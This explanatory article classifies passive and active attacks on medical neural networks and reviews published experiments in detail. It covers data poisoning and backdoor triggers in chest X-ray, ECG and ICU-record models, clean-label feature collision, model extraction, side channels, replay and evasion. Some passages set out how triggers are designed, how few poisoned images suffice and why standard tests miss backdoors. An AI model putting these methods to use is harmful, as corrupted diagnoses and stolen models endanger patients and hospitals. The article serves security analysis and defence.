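# Passive and active attacks on medical neural networks: data poisoning, replay and model extraction

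## How medical neural networks are built, used and exposed to attack

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Given the pixels of a chest X-ray, it can estimate the probability of, for instance, a pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the chest and collapses a lung. A computer develops the rule for turning pixels into an estimate by adjusting the weights over many past examples, without a person writing the rule. Anyone who can influence those examples can therefore affect the network's estimates.

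Hospitals use medical neural networks to read scans, monitor patient signals and answer clinical questions. Youn studied 1,430 devices listed in the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) register of AI-enabled devices on 1 March 2026. Attacks on such systems can be passive, where the attacker learns something from the system without changing it, or active, where the attacker changes its data, model or operation. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) includes data poisoning (tampering with the training examples) and model theft among the threats, according to Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices*. The guidance is a draft and is not binding.

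Chest X-ray classifiers are a convenient case to follow from start to finish because researchers have published their methods for building them and the FDA publishes summaries of those it clears for sale.

### From the hospital archive to a trained network

A developer first needs images with labels. In *CheXpert*, Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) gathered 224,316 chest radiographs of 65,240 patients from Stanford Hospital and released them to the public. The team wrote a program to label the training images from the reports radiologists had already dictated. It searches each report's summary for phrases from a hand-made list, classes each mention as positive, negative or uncertain, and merges the mentions into one label for each of 14 observations. The order of the rules matters because the word "exclude" in "cannot exclude pneumothorax" would trigger the rule for a negative finding,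 so the program checks for "cannot exclude" first and marks the finding uncertain.

The labels contain errors even without an attacker. *CheXpert*'s labeller scored an average F1 (a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms) of 0.899 on negations and 0.770 on uncertain findings, measured against two radiologists' reading of 1,000 reports. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes substantial rates of false positives and false negatives for common conditions. The same program also labelled MIMIC-CXR, a second shared collection of 377,110 X-rays (*VisualCheXbert*, 2021), so about 600,000 images depend on one set of rules. A shared dataset is the earliest point at which an attacker could interfere with the classifier, by contributing images, altering them or changing labels. A modest number of malicious labels would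 be hard to tell apart from the many honest mistakes.

Training comes next. The network computes a probability for each observation, and a formula called the loss measures how far those probabilities lie from the labels. Irvin and colleagues' simplest version, for an X-ray $X$ with labels $y$, amounts to

$$L(X,y) = -\sum_{o} \mathbb{1}\{y_o \neq u\}\,\big[\,y_o \log p_o + (1-y_o)\log(1-p_o)\,\big]$$

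where $o$ runs over the 14 observations, $y_o$ is 1 for present and 0 for absent, $p_o$ is the network's probability that the observation is present, and the factor in front drops any label marked uncertain ($u$). Suppose the network gives a pneumothorax a probability of 0.9. If the label is 1, the loss is 0.11. If someone has flipped the label to 0, the loss is 2.30, about 22 times as large, and the training program will adjust the weights to push that probability down. It has no means of telling a correct label from a false one. The Stanford team's program made such an adjustment after every 16 images and went through the collection three times, which comes to roughly 42,000 adjustments.

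Most developers fine-tune a network that somebody else has already trained, usually on everyday photographs, by continuing the training on a smaller set of medical images. *Secure and Robust Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Qayyum, Qadir and colleagues, 2020) describes the results of fine-tuning as promising but in places contradictory. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, built a pneumothorax classifier this way from ResNet-50, a standard network. The downloaded model gives attackers a second opening. No human can read through its millions of weights, and they may carry a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, the trigger, and which fine-tuning may or may not erase.

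Developers then check the network on images it did not train on. They use a validation set to compare versions and settings, and a separate test set for the final figures. In May 2024, the FDA cleared SmartChest, a chest X-ray tool from the French company Milvue. Milvue trained it on 9,560 images from four French institutions and tested it on American X-rays from other sites, 300 for each of the two findings it detects. Three radiologists decided the correct answers by majority.

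### From the trained network to the clinician's screen

Once the product is in use, the network's weights usually stay fixed. Running the finished network on a new patient's image is called inference, and sending it an image to get an answer is called a query. Clinicians hardly notice making a query with SmartChest, because the hospital's image archive, or PACS (picture archiving and communication system), forwards the X-ray to the software. The software runs the network and returns a small extra image and some text tags to the archive, which help the radiologist decide which case to open next. The whole process takes about 2 seconds with a local server and 28 seconds with a cloud server.

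A classifier of this kind computes class probabilities internally, such as 0.93 for pneumothorax, and compares them with a threshold. SmartChest's tags omit these probabilities and give only "SUSPECTED FINDING" or "CASE PROCESSED", plus the name of the suspected finding. An answer without probabilities is called a hard label, and it gives an outsider much less information about the network.

This part of the path has three more openings for an attacker. The first is the link from sensor to record. qXR-PTX-PE, a competing tool that the FDA cleared in August 2023, can take images from the archive or directly from the X-ray machine, and anyone who controls either connection can alter an image in transit or substitute an old one. The second is the query interface, through which a user can submit thousands of chosen images and collect the answers. The third is the processor. A nearby observer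 may be able to measure its running time, power draw and pattern of memory access during inference, and a hardware disturbance may corrupt the stored weights.

### Who would attack, and what they could reach

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. *SoK* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on attacks against healthcare AI, sorts attackers by their place in the health system, which largely determines what they can access.

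Patients seldom have direct access to the network, but they increasingly supply their own data through telemedicine. A patient might want a false negative to avoid stigma, or a false positive to move up a surgical waiting list. Clinicians have more access because they can submit queries and they handle the images. Their obvious motive is fraud, since a diagnosis can justify a bill. Chang and colleagues point to a US prosecution of 193 people, 76 of them medical professionals, over losses of $1.6 billion. The case is good evidence that the motive exists, but it doesn't show that anybody has acted on it through a neural network.

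Insurers and drug companies perhaps have the most money at stake and the least direct access, so they would probably need an accomplice. Finlayson and colleagues described two such attacks, both hypothetical in 2018. In one, an insurer subtly alters mildly abnormal eye scans so that fewer patients qualify for surgery. In the other, a company running a drug trial does the same to chest scans so that tumours appear to shrink. Both attacks assume that payers or regulators would let an algorithm make the decision. The cleared triage tools described above do not have that role; a radiologist still reads every image.

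A competitor wants the product without paying to collect and label the data. Its only access may be an ordinary customer account, which lets it send queries.

Criminals outside the hospital usually start with no control over the model or its training data, but they have experience with old hospital software. Chang and colleagues name vulnerable PACS installations and machines still running Windows XP as ways in for ransomware, which locks a hospital's systems until the hospital pays. The same foothold could let an intruder shut down a diagnostic system or poison the data for its next version. A saboteur who only wants the system to fail could use it too. A supplier that hosts a model in the cloud, by contrast, has access to nearly everything. Researchers mostly assume such suppliers are "honest-but-curious", meaning that they run the model correctly but may look at data they should not. This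 assumption is convenient, but it fails if an employee is dishonest.

### White-box and black-box access

An attacker's knowledge of a system matters as much as their access to it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), defines white-box attacks as those in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture (the arrangement of its layers). In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to send it queries. Grey-box attacks cover the wide range in between, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. Researchers use white-box experiments mainly to find the worst case, while black-box experiments better show what a customer or an outsider could do.

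Finlayson and colleagues' attacks on a pneumothorax classifier show how much an attacker can gain from access to a network's weights. They left the training unchanged and altered the input images by amounts too small for a person to notice. The network classified 94.9% of ordinary X-rays correctly. Its accuracy fell to 0% when they computed the alterations from its own weights, and to 15.1% in a black-box attack, where they computed them on a separately trained network and carried the images over. The gap was wider on skin photographs, where accuracy was 0% and 37.9% respectively. By NIST's definitions, the black-box attack is closer to grey-box, because the separate network had the same architecture as the target. An attacker who had to guess the architecture might do worse.

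### How to read the success figures

Sensitivity and specificity are measures from ordinary medical testing. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the test detects, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the test correctly clears. In the FDA's summary for qXR-PTX-PE, the software flagged 190 of the 201 X-rays with a pneumothorax, a sensitivity of 94.5%, and did not flag 397 of the 412 without one, a specificity of 96.4%.

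Both figures depend on where the developer sets the threshold, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not. AUROC is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen X-ray with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen X-ray without it. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random scoring gives 0.5.

Researchers who study attacks use three more measures. Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on inputs that nobody has tampered with. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the model does what the attacker intended. Agreement, which is used when an attacker copies a model, is the share of test inputs on which the copy (the thief model) gives the same answer as the original (the victim model).

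The numbers in the table are invented. Three models classify the same 1,000 X-rays, 100 with a pneumothorax and 900 without. The thief model is a copy of the clean one. For the last row, the attacker adds a trigger, such as a small bright square in one corner, to the 100 pneumothorax X-rays, hoping the model will classify them as "clear".

| Measure | Clean model | Backdoored model | Thief model |
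|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 92/100 = 92.0% | 91/100 = 91.0% | 88/100 = 88.0% |
| Specificity | 864/900 = 96.0% | 865/900 = 96.1% | 855/900 = 95.0% |
| Clean accuracy | 956/1,000 = 95.6% | 956/1,000 = 95.6% | 943/1,000 = 94.3% |
| AUROC | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Agreement with the clean model | – | – | 957/1,000 = 95.7% |
| Attack success rate | 8/100 = 8% | 97/100 = 97% | 12/100 = 12% |

Some of these figures are less impressive than they look. A program that answered "clear" to every image would have a clean accuracy of 90% and a sensitivity of zero. It would also agree with the clean model on 872 of the 1,000 images, which makes the copy's 95.7% agreement less remarkable. Unlike accuracy, agreement also counts mistakes the copy shares with the clean model as successes. The clean model has an "attack success rate" of 8% although it contains no backdoor, because it misses 8 of the 100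 cases anyway. An attack success rate therefore means little without an untampered model's rate on the same images.

Suppose a hospital tests the backdoored model on 1,000 ordinary X-rays, labeled by radiologists, before buying it. The results are the first four rows of the table. Clean accuracy and AUROC are identical to those of the model without the backdoor, and the sensitivity differs by a single patient. A test of this size could not distinguish that difference from chance: for qXR-PTX-PE, with 201 positive cases, the 95% confidence interval on sensitivity runs from 90.4% to 97.2%. Much larger changes can also go undetected. Irvin and colleagues compared ignoring uncertain labels with counting them all as positive, which affected nearly 16% of the studies for atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung). The AUROC for that condition on their 200 validation studies rose from 0.818 to 0.858,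 but the two confidence intervals still overlapped.

A bigger test set would not help much, because only the last row reveals the backdoor, and filling it in requires images with the trigger. NIST notes that backdoor attacks require control over both training and deployment data, since the attacker plants the pattern in training and presents it again after deployment. The pattern is absent between those stages. X-rays from other hospitals, which the makers of both cleared tools used for testing, do not contain the square either, though testing on them is a sound way to check whether a network has merely memorised the quirks of its training sites. Holding back part of the original dataset for testing could be worse. If the attacker's images are spread through the whole dataset, some end up in the test portion with their false labels, and each time one of them activates the backdoor, the evaluation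 counts the network's answer as correct.

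## Passive and active attacks: how the threats are classified

The division between passive and active attacks comes from network security, where the usual example is a wiretap. An eavesdropper who only listens to a line learns what passes along it, while one who cuts into the line can also change the messages. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007), written for the engineers who develop internet standards, defines an active attack as one that "attempts to alter system resources or affect their operation", and a passive attack as one in which the attacker tries to learn or use information from a system without affecting its resources.

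NIST's *Glossary of Key Information Security Terms* defines an active attack more briefly than Shirey does, as one that "alters a system or data". *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), includes energy-latency attacks, which the two definitions seem to classify differently. In these attacks, someone with ordinary query access submits inputs that make a network use far more energy or time than usual. No weight or patient record changes, so the attack is hard to call active under the glossary's definition. It is clearly active under Shirey's, because other users have to wait. Shirey's wider definition suits hospitals better, since a late warning can also harm a patient.

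### From wiretaps to neural networks

In *New Passive and Active Attacks on Deep Neural Networks in Medical Applications*, Gongye, Li and colleagues (2020) applied the terms "passive" and "active" to attacks on networks of the kind that read chest X-rays. Their two passive attacks both steal a network through a side channel, which is information that leaks from the way a computation runs. In one, a spy program monitors the processor's cache (a small, fast memory that programs share) to work out the network's structure. In the other, the attacker measures how long the arithmetic takes and calculates the weights from the timings. The two active attacks are adversarial inputs, which are images with small, deliberate alterations, and fault injection, in which the attacker disturbs the hardware to cause errors in the computation.

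The passive attackers do more than observe. The spy program keeps clearing entries from the shared cache, and the attacker who measures timings chooses the inputs. Clearing a cache entry affects a system resource and may slow the network very slightly, so a strict reader of Shirey's definition could call the cache attack active. Gongye and colleagues' passive label works only if such side effects don't count. On that reading, an attack is active if it changes the network's data, weights or answers, or noticeably disrupts its service. The spy program does none of these things, so the radiologist still gets the same answer.

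A passive attack can still help an attacker prepare an active one. Gongye and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows a network's details can compute better adversarial images and choose more damaging faults. The gap between white-box and black-box results in Finlayson and colleagues' experiments supports the claim about adversarial images.

### Eight attacks by stage and harm

Attacks also differ in when they happen (during training, while data are in transit, or at inference) and in the harm they cause. A loss of confidentiality means somebody learns what they should not, a loss of integrity means data or answers become wrong, and a loss of availability means clinicians cannot get an answer when they need it.

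In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that a trained network misclassifies it. Chang and colleagues tested this on BiomedCLIP, a network trained on 15 million pairs of biomedical images and texts. They had full access to its weights and altered 100 images that it had classified correctly, changing each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. Its accuracy on those images fell to 5%.

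In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a particular patient's record was in the training data. Training lowers the loss on the training examples, so an unusually low loss suggests the network has seen the record. Membership alone can reveal a diagnosis if, for instance, everyone in the dataset had the same rare disease. The threat depends heavily on what the attacker already has. Chang and colleagues attacked a network that classifies electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and reached an AUROC of 0.659 when the attacker had similar data and could train 16 imitation networks. An attacker who could only query the network and already held 1% of its training records reached 0.539, little better than guessing.

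In model inversion, the attacker works backwards from a model to its training data. Vassilev and colleagues note that the result resembles the training images but does not reproduce any single one. The attack can still expose a patient. Chang and colleagues cite an attack on a model for dosing warfarin, a blood thinner, in which the attacker inferred a patient's genetic traits but needed some prior information about the patient.

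| Attack | Passive or active | Stage | Immediate harm | Where a trace may remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning, including backdoors | Active | Training; a backdoor also needs the trigger at inference | Integrity or availability | Images and labels in the training set |
| Replay | Passive while recording, active when resending | Data in transit | Confidentiality, then integrity | An exact copy of earlier data |
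| Extraction by query | Passive | Inference | Confidentiality of the model | The owner's log of queries |
| Extraction by side channel | Passive | Inference | Confidentiality of the model | The processor's activity; sometimes the query log |
| Fault injection | Active | Inference | Integrity or availability | Corrupted weights or wrong answers |
| Evasion | Active | Inference, or data in transit | Integrity | The altered image |
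| Membership inference | Passive | Inference | Confidentiality of patients | The query log, if the attacker uses queries |
| Model inversion | Passive | Inference | Confidentiality of patients | The query log, if the attacker uses queries |

Poisoning can harm a network's integrity or its availability, depending on the attacker's aim. An attacker can compromise integrity by making the network miss a particular condition, or availability by spoiling so much of the training data that the network becomes useless.

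Some confidentiality attacks are active, though the table might suggest otherwise. Vassilev and colleagues describe property inference, in which the attacker learns an overall fact about the training data, such as the share of patients with a sensitive trait. Researchers found that this was more effective if they poisoned the training data first. This version of the attack is active because the attacker alters the model, even though they only want to learn something.

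### Replay and extraction by query

Shirey defines a replay attack as the malicious or fraudulent repetition of a valid transmission, and links the term to active wiretapping. Suppose an attacker records the signal from a patient's heart monitor on Monday. The attack is passive at this stage because it does not affect the flow of data. It becomes active on Tuesday, when the attacker alters that flow by sending the recording to the nurses' station as if it were live, giving the station a false picture of the patient.

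In a replay attack, recording the data may leave no trace, so the defender's best chance of detecting the attack is when the attacker resends the data. Every value is still genuine, so a check for altered data will not detect the replay. The receiver therefore needs proof that the data are fresh. One common method is for the receiver to send a nonce, a number used only once, and expect it back with the data.

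Shirey's definition of a replay attack also covers people who repeat their own transmissions. For example, a patient might upload last month's normal blood-sugar readings to hide this month's. This attack has no passive stage because the patient doesn't intercept anything, and encrypting the connection would not prevent it.

Extraction by query is hard to classify for a different reason. The attacker sends the victim model many images, collects the answers and trains a thief model on them. This does not change the victim's weights, its training data or its answers to everyone else, so the attack is passive if attacks are classified by effect. But the attacker must contact the victim model thousands of times, whereas a wiretapper never has to contact the people on the line. If attacks were classified by interaction, extraction by query would be active, along with most membership inference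 and the timing attack of Gongye and colleagues.

Extraction by query can also be what Shirey's glossary calls an inside attack, when a customer uses an authorised account in a way the owner did not approve. The glossary's term "off-line" applies to the stage in which the attacker analyses the data on a computer of their own choosing. The owner can observe the queries, but not the training of the thief model.

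Evasion can begin in the same way. An attacker without access to the weights may send many trial images to find an alteration that works, and those trials could look much like extraction in the owner's log. But the evasion attacker eventually puts an altered image where somebody will rely on the model's answer, such as in a patient's record or an insurance claim. The attack is then active because it affects a decision about a patient.

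Rowhammer can be used in both active and passive attacks, so the name of a method also does not determine how an attack is classified. In Rowhammer, a program accesses parts of a computer's memory so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring parts. Gongye and colleagues list it as a way to inject faults, while Vassilev and colleagues cite researchers who used it to extract a network. The attack is active, whatever its purpose, if the flipped bits belong to the victim's weights. It is passive if they belong only to the attacker's own memory and reveal something about the data next to them, because the victim's weights stay intact.

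### Why the choice matters for detection

Network engineers generally expect to prevent passive attacks and detect active ones. They encrypt the line against wiretappers, who change nothing that an alarm could detect. Encryption also works against the recording stage of a replay attack. It fails against model extraction by query because the attacker is one of the two parties to the encrypted connection.

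A vendor that keeps a log records every query the attacker makes, so it can look for an account that submits far more images than a hospital of its size would produce, or images that don't resemble those of real patients. A vendor that took "passive" to mean "undetectable" would miss these signs. The label "passive" fits the cache attack better, since the spy program never queries the network and leaves nothing in the vendor's log.

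Active attacks change something, so a defender can look for the change by comparing the current version with an earlier one. If a hospital fingerprinted the weights when it installed the software and checked them every day, it would detect a fault that had altered the stored copy, but not one that disturbed a single computation and then vanished. The comparison also needs a clean original. If an attacker poisoned a dataset before the developer first downloaded it, the developer has no earlier version to compare it with.

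Passive and active attacks therefore seem best defined by their effect, with a separate note on whether the attacker has to interact with the victim. A hospital can then judge from the effect whether patients may already have received wrong answers, and the vendor can decide whether its logs are worth searching based on whether the attack required interaction.

### Other classifications

Machine-learning researchers also classify attacks as causative or exploratory. Causative attacks influence training, while exploratory attacks probe or deceive a trained network. Poisoning is causative, and extraction, membership inference and evasion are exploratory, so stealing a model falls in the same group as altering a scan to hide a tumour. The scheme helps a developer decide whether to investigate the period during or after training, but it is much less useful to a hospital that wants to know whether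 its patients are at risk. Fault injection fits the scheme poorly because it happens after training but can change the network's weights, as poisoning does.

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack takes place, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge, rather than as passive or active. For networks that classify images or signals, the main goals are to break availability, integrity or privacy. For systems that generate text, which would include a chatbot that answers clinical questions, they add misuse, where the attacker gets around the developer's restrictions on the model.

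The attacker capabilities are the most practical part of the scheme, because a developer can ask who has each one. They include control of the training data, the model's parameters, the source code and the inputs at inference, as well as query access. Query access alone is enough for many forms of extraction and membership inference.

The taxonomy has two drawbacks for medical use. It groups model theft with the exposure of training data under "privacy", although theft mainly costs a company money and exposure can harm patients. It also leaves attacks that resemble traditional cyberattacks to other taxonomies, and its index has no class for replay or fault injection. This exclusion is somewhat inconsistent, since the taxonomy lists side channels and Rowhammer as ways to extract a model. A hospital using it as a checklist would have to add replayed signals and hardware faults.

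Chang and colleagues use a similar list of goals and add two. A fairness attack makes a model treat some groups of patients worse than others, generally by poisoning. An explainability attack alters the explanation that accompanies an answer, such as a map of the image regions that influenced it. Some explainability attacks leave the diagnosis unchanged, so a test of accuracy would not detect them, and a clinician would see a correct answer with a misleading explanation.

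### What researchers have studied

In the same review, Chang and colleagues included 101 papers on attacks and defences in the security and privacy of medical AI. They report that 43.8% of studies dealt with evasion, 8.2% with attacks on availability, and 41.1% with diagnosis from images. The last figure overlaps with the other two because it groups studies by medical field, not by type of attack.

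Chang and colleagues do not say how many studies these percentages are based on. The only total of 101 or fewer that produces all three is 73, which would mean 32 studies of evasion, 6 of availability and 30 of image diagnosis. The total probably covers only the attack studies, since the review lists 32 defence studies in a separate table. The numbers are so small that one more paper on availability would raise its share from 8.2% to 9.5%.

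Chang and colleagues' search method also affects the result. Of the 101 papers, 28 came from nine leading conferences on computer security and machine learning, 27 from a preprint server, and 46 from Google Scholar, where the team read the first ten pages of about 19,000 results. None of the nine conferences specialises in hardware, whereas Gongye and colleagues presented their work at a conference on computer-aided design. The search terms required a mention of machine learning, artificial intelligence or neural networks, so the search could easily have missed a study that replayed commands to an insulin pump. The review's table of attacks has no column for model extraction, replay or hardware faults, so its percentages don't measure how much work exists on any of them.

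Even a perfect count would measure only which attacks researchers have studied. Chang and colleagues explain that health data are mostly private, which restricts researchers to public datasets, and that ethical concerns limit tests on working systems. Large public collections of chest X-rays make image classifiers easy to attack in a laboratory. The team found no attacks on the AI in surgical robots but suggested that researchers and attackers may both lack access to it, so finding none is only weak evidence that the robots are safe.

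For many of the gaps, Chang and colleagues predict that an attack that works on one kind of medical data will probably work on a similar kind. Their own experiments gave this mixed support. Backdoors worked on ECG classifiers, as they had expected from earlier work on other signals. Membership inference also worked on these classifiers under generous assumptions, but the weaker attacker described above did about as well as guessing.

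The counts are least useful for estimating how often attacks happen. Ransomware that shuts down a hospital's image archive also makes the diagnostic neural network unavailable, but the criminals are not attacking the neural network itself. Because the review covers attacks on AI models, the 8.2% would not include such an incident, regardless of how many patients it affected.

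## Training experiments with medical images, signals and records

Researchers have poisoned the training data of networks that analyze chest X-rays, microscope slides, heart recordings and intensive-care records. They nearly always used public datasets and networks they had trained themselves. Most of their backdoors worked, in one case with fewer than 50 altered images. But the attackers in these experiments had advantages that a real attacker might lack, such as being able to choose the labels.

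### Choosing the poison and training the network

*Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), describes the attack as two optimisation problems, one inside the other:

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; L(V, \theta^{*}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^{*} \in \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathcal{L}(D \cup D_p^{\delta},\, \theta)$$

The inner problem, on the right, is ordinary training. The developer finds the weights $\theta^{*}$ with the lowest loss on the clean data $D$ and the poisoned data $D_p^{\delta}$ together, because they don't know which is which. In the outer problem, the attacker picks the changes $\delta$ from the set $\Delta$ of changes they can make, so that the trained network has the highest possible loss on unseen clean images $V$. The attacker can influence the weights only through the data.

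This version describes an attacker who wants the network to fail on everything. Someone planting a backdoor wants it to behave well on ordinary images, so their outer problem is

$$\min_{\delta \in \Delta} \; L(V, \theta^{*}) + L(V_t, \theta^{*})$$

where $V_t$ contains images with the trigger and the labels the attacker would like them to receive. A low first term means high clean accuracy, and a low second term means a high attack success rate.

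Finding the most effective poison takes a lot of computation, because the only sure way to judge a candidate is to train a network on it. Training the Stanford chest X-ray network took roughly 42,000 adjustments, so comparing 1,000 candidates would take 42 million. Cinà and colleagues describe several shortcuts, such as tracing the effect of each poisoned image backwards through the training. In most medical experiments, researchers skip the search. They pick a trigger by hand, add it to a share of the training data and measure the effect, so their results may understate what an attacker who did search could do with the same access.

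### Label flipping, clean-label poisoning and backdoors

*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by whether the attacker alters the labels, the inputs or both. Changing only the labels is called label flipping. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters the images slightly but keeps their correct labels, so a radiologist who checked the labels would find nothing wrong. Most backdoor attacks alter both inputs and labels.

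Clean-label poisoning sounds as though it shouldn't work, since every label is true. One method, called feature collision, relies on the way a network represents images internally. Suppose the attacker wants the network to miss the pneumothorax in one particular scan, $z$. They take a normal scan, $x$, and look for a small change $\delta$ that minimises

$$\lVert \phi(x+\delta) - \phi(z) \rVert^2$$

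where $\phi$ is the part of the network that turns an image into a list of features. The altered scan still looks normal to a person, but to the network it resembles $z$. Training on it with the label "clear" teaches the network to call $z$ clear too. The method suits fine-tuning, where $\phi$ often stays fixed, and Cinà and colleagues report that it becomes less effective when the attacker knows less about $\phi$.

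Suppose a developer trains a network on 10,000 X-rays, and an attacker who wants to plant a backdoor has contributed 100 of them. These 100 show a pneumothorax but have a small white square in one corner and the label "clear". Another 1,000 show a pneumothorax without the square and have the correct label. Early in training, the network gives all 1,100 images a 0.9 probability of pneumothorax, whether or not they have the square. The table shows the total loss on these images and how two possible adjustments would change it.

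| Network's behaviour | Loss on 1,000 correctly labelled cases | Loss on 100 poisoned cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every pneumothorax 0.9 | 105 | 230 | 336 |
| Gives every pneumothorax 0.8 | 223 | 161 | 384 |
| Gives 0.9 without the square and 0.05 with it | 105 | 5 | 110 |

Learning to respond to the square cuts the total loss by two thirds, whereas becoming less confident about every pneumothorax would increase it. Training therefore pushes the network towards the backdoor, which need not change its answers on ordinary X-rays.

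Without the square, the same 100 false labels would have little effect. The network could not tell the mislabelled X-rays from the others, so it would minimise its loss by giving them all a pneumothorax probability of 1,000/1,100, or 0.91. At a threshold of 0.5, it would still detect every pneumothorax. An attacker flipping labels at random would need about as many false labels as true ones to change that.

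Chang and colleagues found much the same pattern when they flipped labels at random. They used MIMIC-III, a public collection of hospital records, to train six kinds of model to predict deaths in intensive care. A small neural network was 89.8% accurate with clean labels, 87.5% with 10% of them flipped and 80.9% with 30% flipped. Its accuracy fell to 42.3% with 50% flipped, when the labels carry no information. They also corrupted organ outlines in abdominal CT scans. With 10% of the training scans poisoned, the Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between the model's outlines and the correct ones (1 is perfect), fell by only 0.03, to 0.88.

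Some of this apparent robustness probably isn't real. One of the six models, a support vector machine, was 88.5% accurate at every share of flipped labels up to 10% and 11.5% accurate at 50%. These figures add up to 100%, as they would if 88.5% of the patients survived and the model predicted survival for every patient at the lower shares and death for every patient at 50%. Such a model would have learned nothing about individual patients, so poisoning could hardly damage it. Random flipping is also a weak attack. Cinà and colleagues note that it can be far from optimal, although finding the best labels to flip is computationally intractable.

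### Backdoors in chest X-ray networks

In *Explainability Matters*, Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021) planted backdoors in a network for detecting 14 conditions on chest X-rays. They used 112,120 images from 30,805 patients, released by the US National Institutes of Health. They added a trigger, a black square one to four pixels wide, to 40% of the training images and relabelled those images as showing only one chosen condition.

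The team counted an attack as successful if the network gave the chosen condition a probability of at least 0.6 on a triggered image of a patient who did not have it. With a 3×3 square, the attack succeeded on 99.9% of images. The AUROC on clean images was 0.851, against 0.846 in a control trained on clean data. These are the best values from any point in training, and the best success rate and the best AUROC may come from different points. This matters little for the 3×3 square in a fixed position, because its worst values were 99.4% and 0.813. Smaller squares were less reliable. A single black pixel could reach 100%, but its worst results were much weaker.

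The control also reached an "attack success rate" of up to 57.4%, so more than half of the main reported rate might have occurred without a backdoor. A stricter threshold of 0.9 separates the two networks more clearly, with rates of 26.8% for the control and 99.8% for the backdoored network. However, the backdoored network's rate at this threshold dropped as low as 67.4% during training, and the attacker cannot choose when the developer stops training.

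Placing the square at random made little difference, with attack success rates between 96.3% and 99.4% at the lower threshold. The network had learned to recognise the square wherever it appeared. The attack would also be hard to notice in use if the attacker used the trigger rarely. When one test image in 1,000 had the trigger, the overall AUROC was 0.852 at best, and it fell to 0.761 only when one in ten did.

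The attack's weak point is that the attacker would have had to alter 40% of the training images, which is more than 22,000 even if the developer had trained on only half the collection. At least 40% of the training set would then be labelled with the chosen condition, and a developer who counted the labels would probably notice.

Later results suggest that an attacker needs far fewer images. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (Tamang, 2026) describes an attack on PneumoniaMNIST, whose training set has 4,708 chest X-rays shrunk to 28×28 pixels. Tamang put a white 3×3 square on some of the pneumonia images and relabelled them as normal. With 1% of the training set poisoned, about 47 images, the network classified 98.9% of pneumonia images with the square as normal, compared with 2.9% for an unpoisoned network. Accuracy on clean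 images was 86.9%, against 86.6% without the attack.

A 3×3 square is large in such a small image. In a picture 224 pixels wide, a square covering the same share would measure 24×24 pixels, and a radiologist would see it at once. The PneumoniaMNIST task is also simple, with only two possible answers. The result shows that a small share can be enough, but it would be risky to assume that 1% is enough for a full-size network with 14 conditions.

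An attacker can make a trigger less visible by hiding it in an image's frequencies. Any image can be broken down into wave patterns, from broad shading to fine detail, and changing the strength of some of them spreads a trigger thinly over the whole picture. Feng and colleagues used this method in their FIBA attack (2022). According to Tamang, they tested it on skin-lesion, kidney-tumour and endoscopy images, and measured whether it could get past existing defences.

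### Heart recordings and patient records

Chang and colleagues planted a backdoor in a network that sorts ECGs into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), other rhythms and noise. The network was the winning entry in a 2017 public competition, which also supplied the 8,528 recordings. The trigger was a cosine wave that took up 2% or 5% of each recording. In a 30-second ECG, 2% is 0.6 seconds, about the length of one fast heartbeat. They wanted the trigger to make the network report atrial fibrillation, which could lead to false alarms.

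With the shorter wave and 5% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded on 97.7% of triggered recordings, and clean accuracy fell from 85.1% to 83.1%. At 1%, the same attack never succeeded. The threshold for this network and trigger therefore seems to lie between 1% and 5%, whereas 1% was enough for Tamang's X-rays. An attacker who couldn't train a similar network first would have to guess how much data to poison.

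Patient records need a different kind of trigger because some values can't plausibly change. A patient's height should stay the same throughout a stay in intensive care, but blood pressure varies. Chang and colleagues therefore added small random shifts only to the numerical measurements that vary, again using MIMIC-III to predict deaths. With 1% of the records poisoned, the attack succeeded 94.1% of the time against logistic regression, a much simpler model than a neural network, and clean accuracy barely changed. Chang and colleagues do not say which outcome they targeted. If it was survival, the figure would be far less impressive, because most patients survive and the model would have predicted survival for most of them anyway.

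Joe and colleagues attacked a related system, which decides whether to admit a patient to intensive care. Chang and colleagues cite them for the point that a trigger in health records must reflect the mix of data types to go unnoticed.

### Federated training with malicious hospitals

In federated learning, hospitals train a shared network without pooling their patients' data. A central server sends out the current network, each hospital trains it a little on its own records, and the server averages the updates. The server never receives the records, so it can't inspect them for poisoned data.

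Chang and colleagues repeated their ECG attack with 100 simulated clients. In each of 100 rounds, the server picked 20 clients at random. Without an attack, the shared network was 70.2% accurate, compared with 85.1% for the centrally trained one.

| Malicious clients | 10% of their data poisoned | 20% poisoned | 40% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 | 22.8% | 42.3% | 60.3% |
| 30 of 100 | 24.2% | 33.9% | 65.4% |
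| 50 of 100 | 17.0% | 47.9% | 71.0% |

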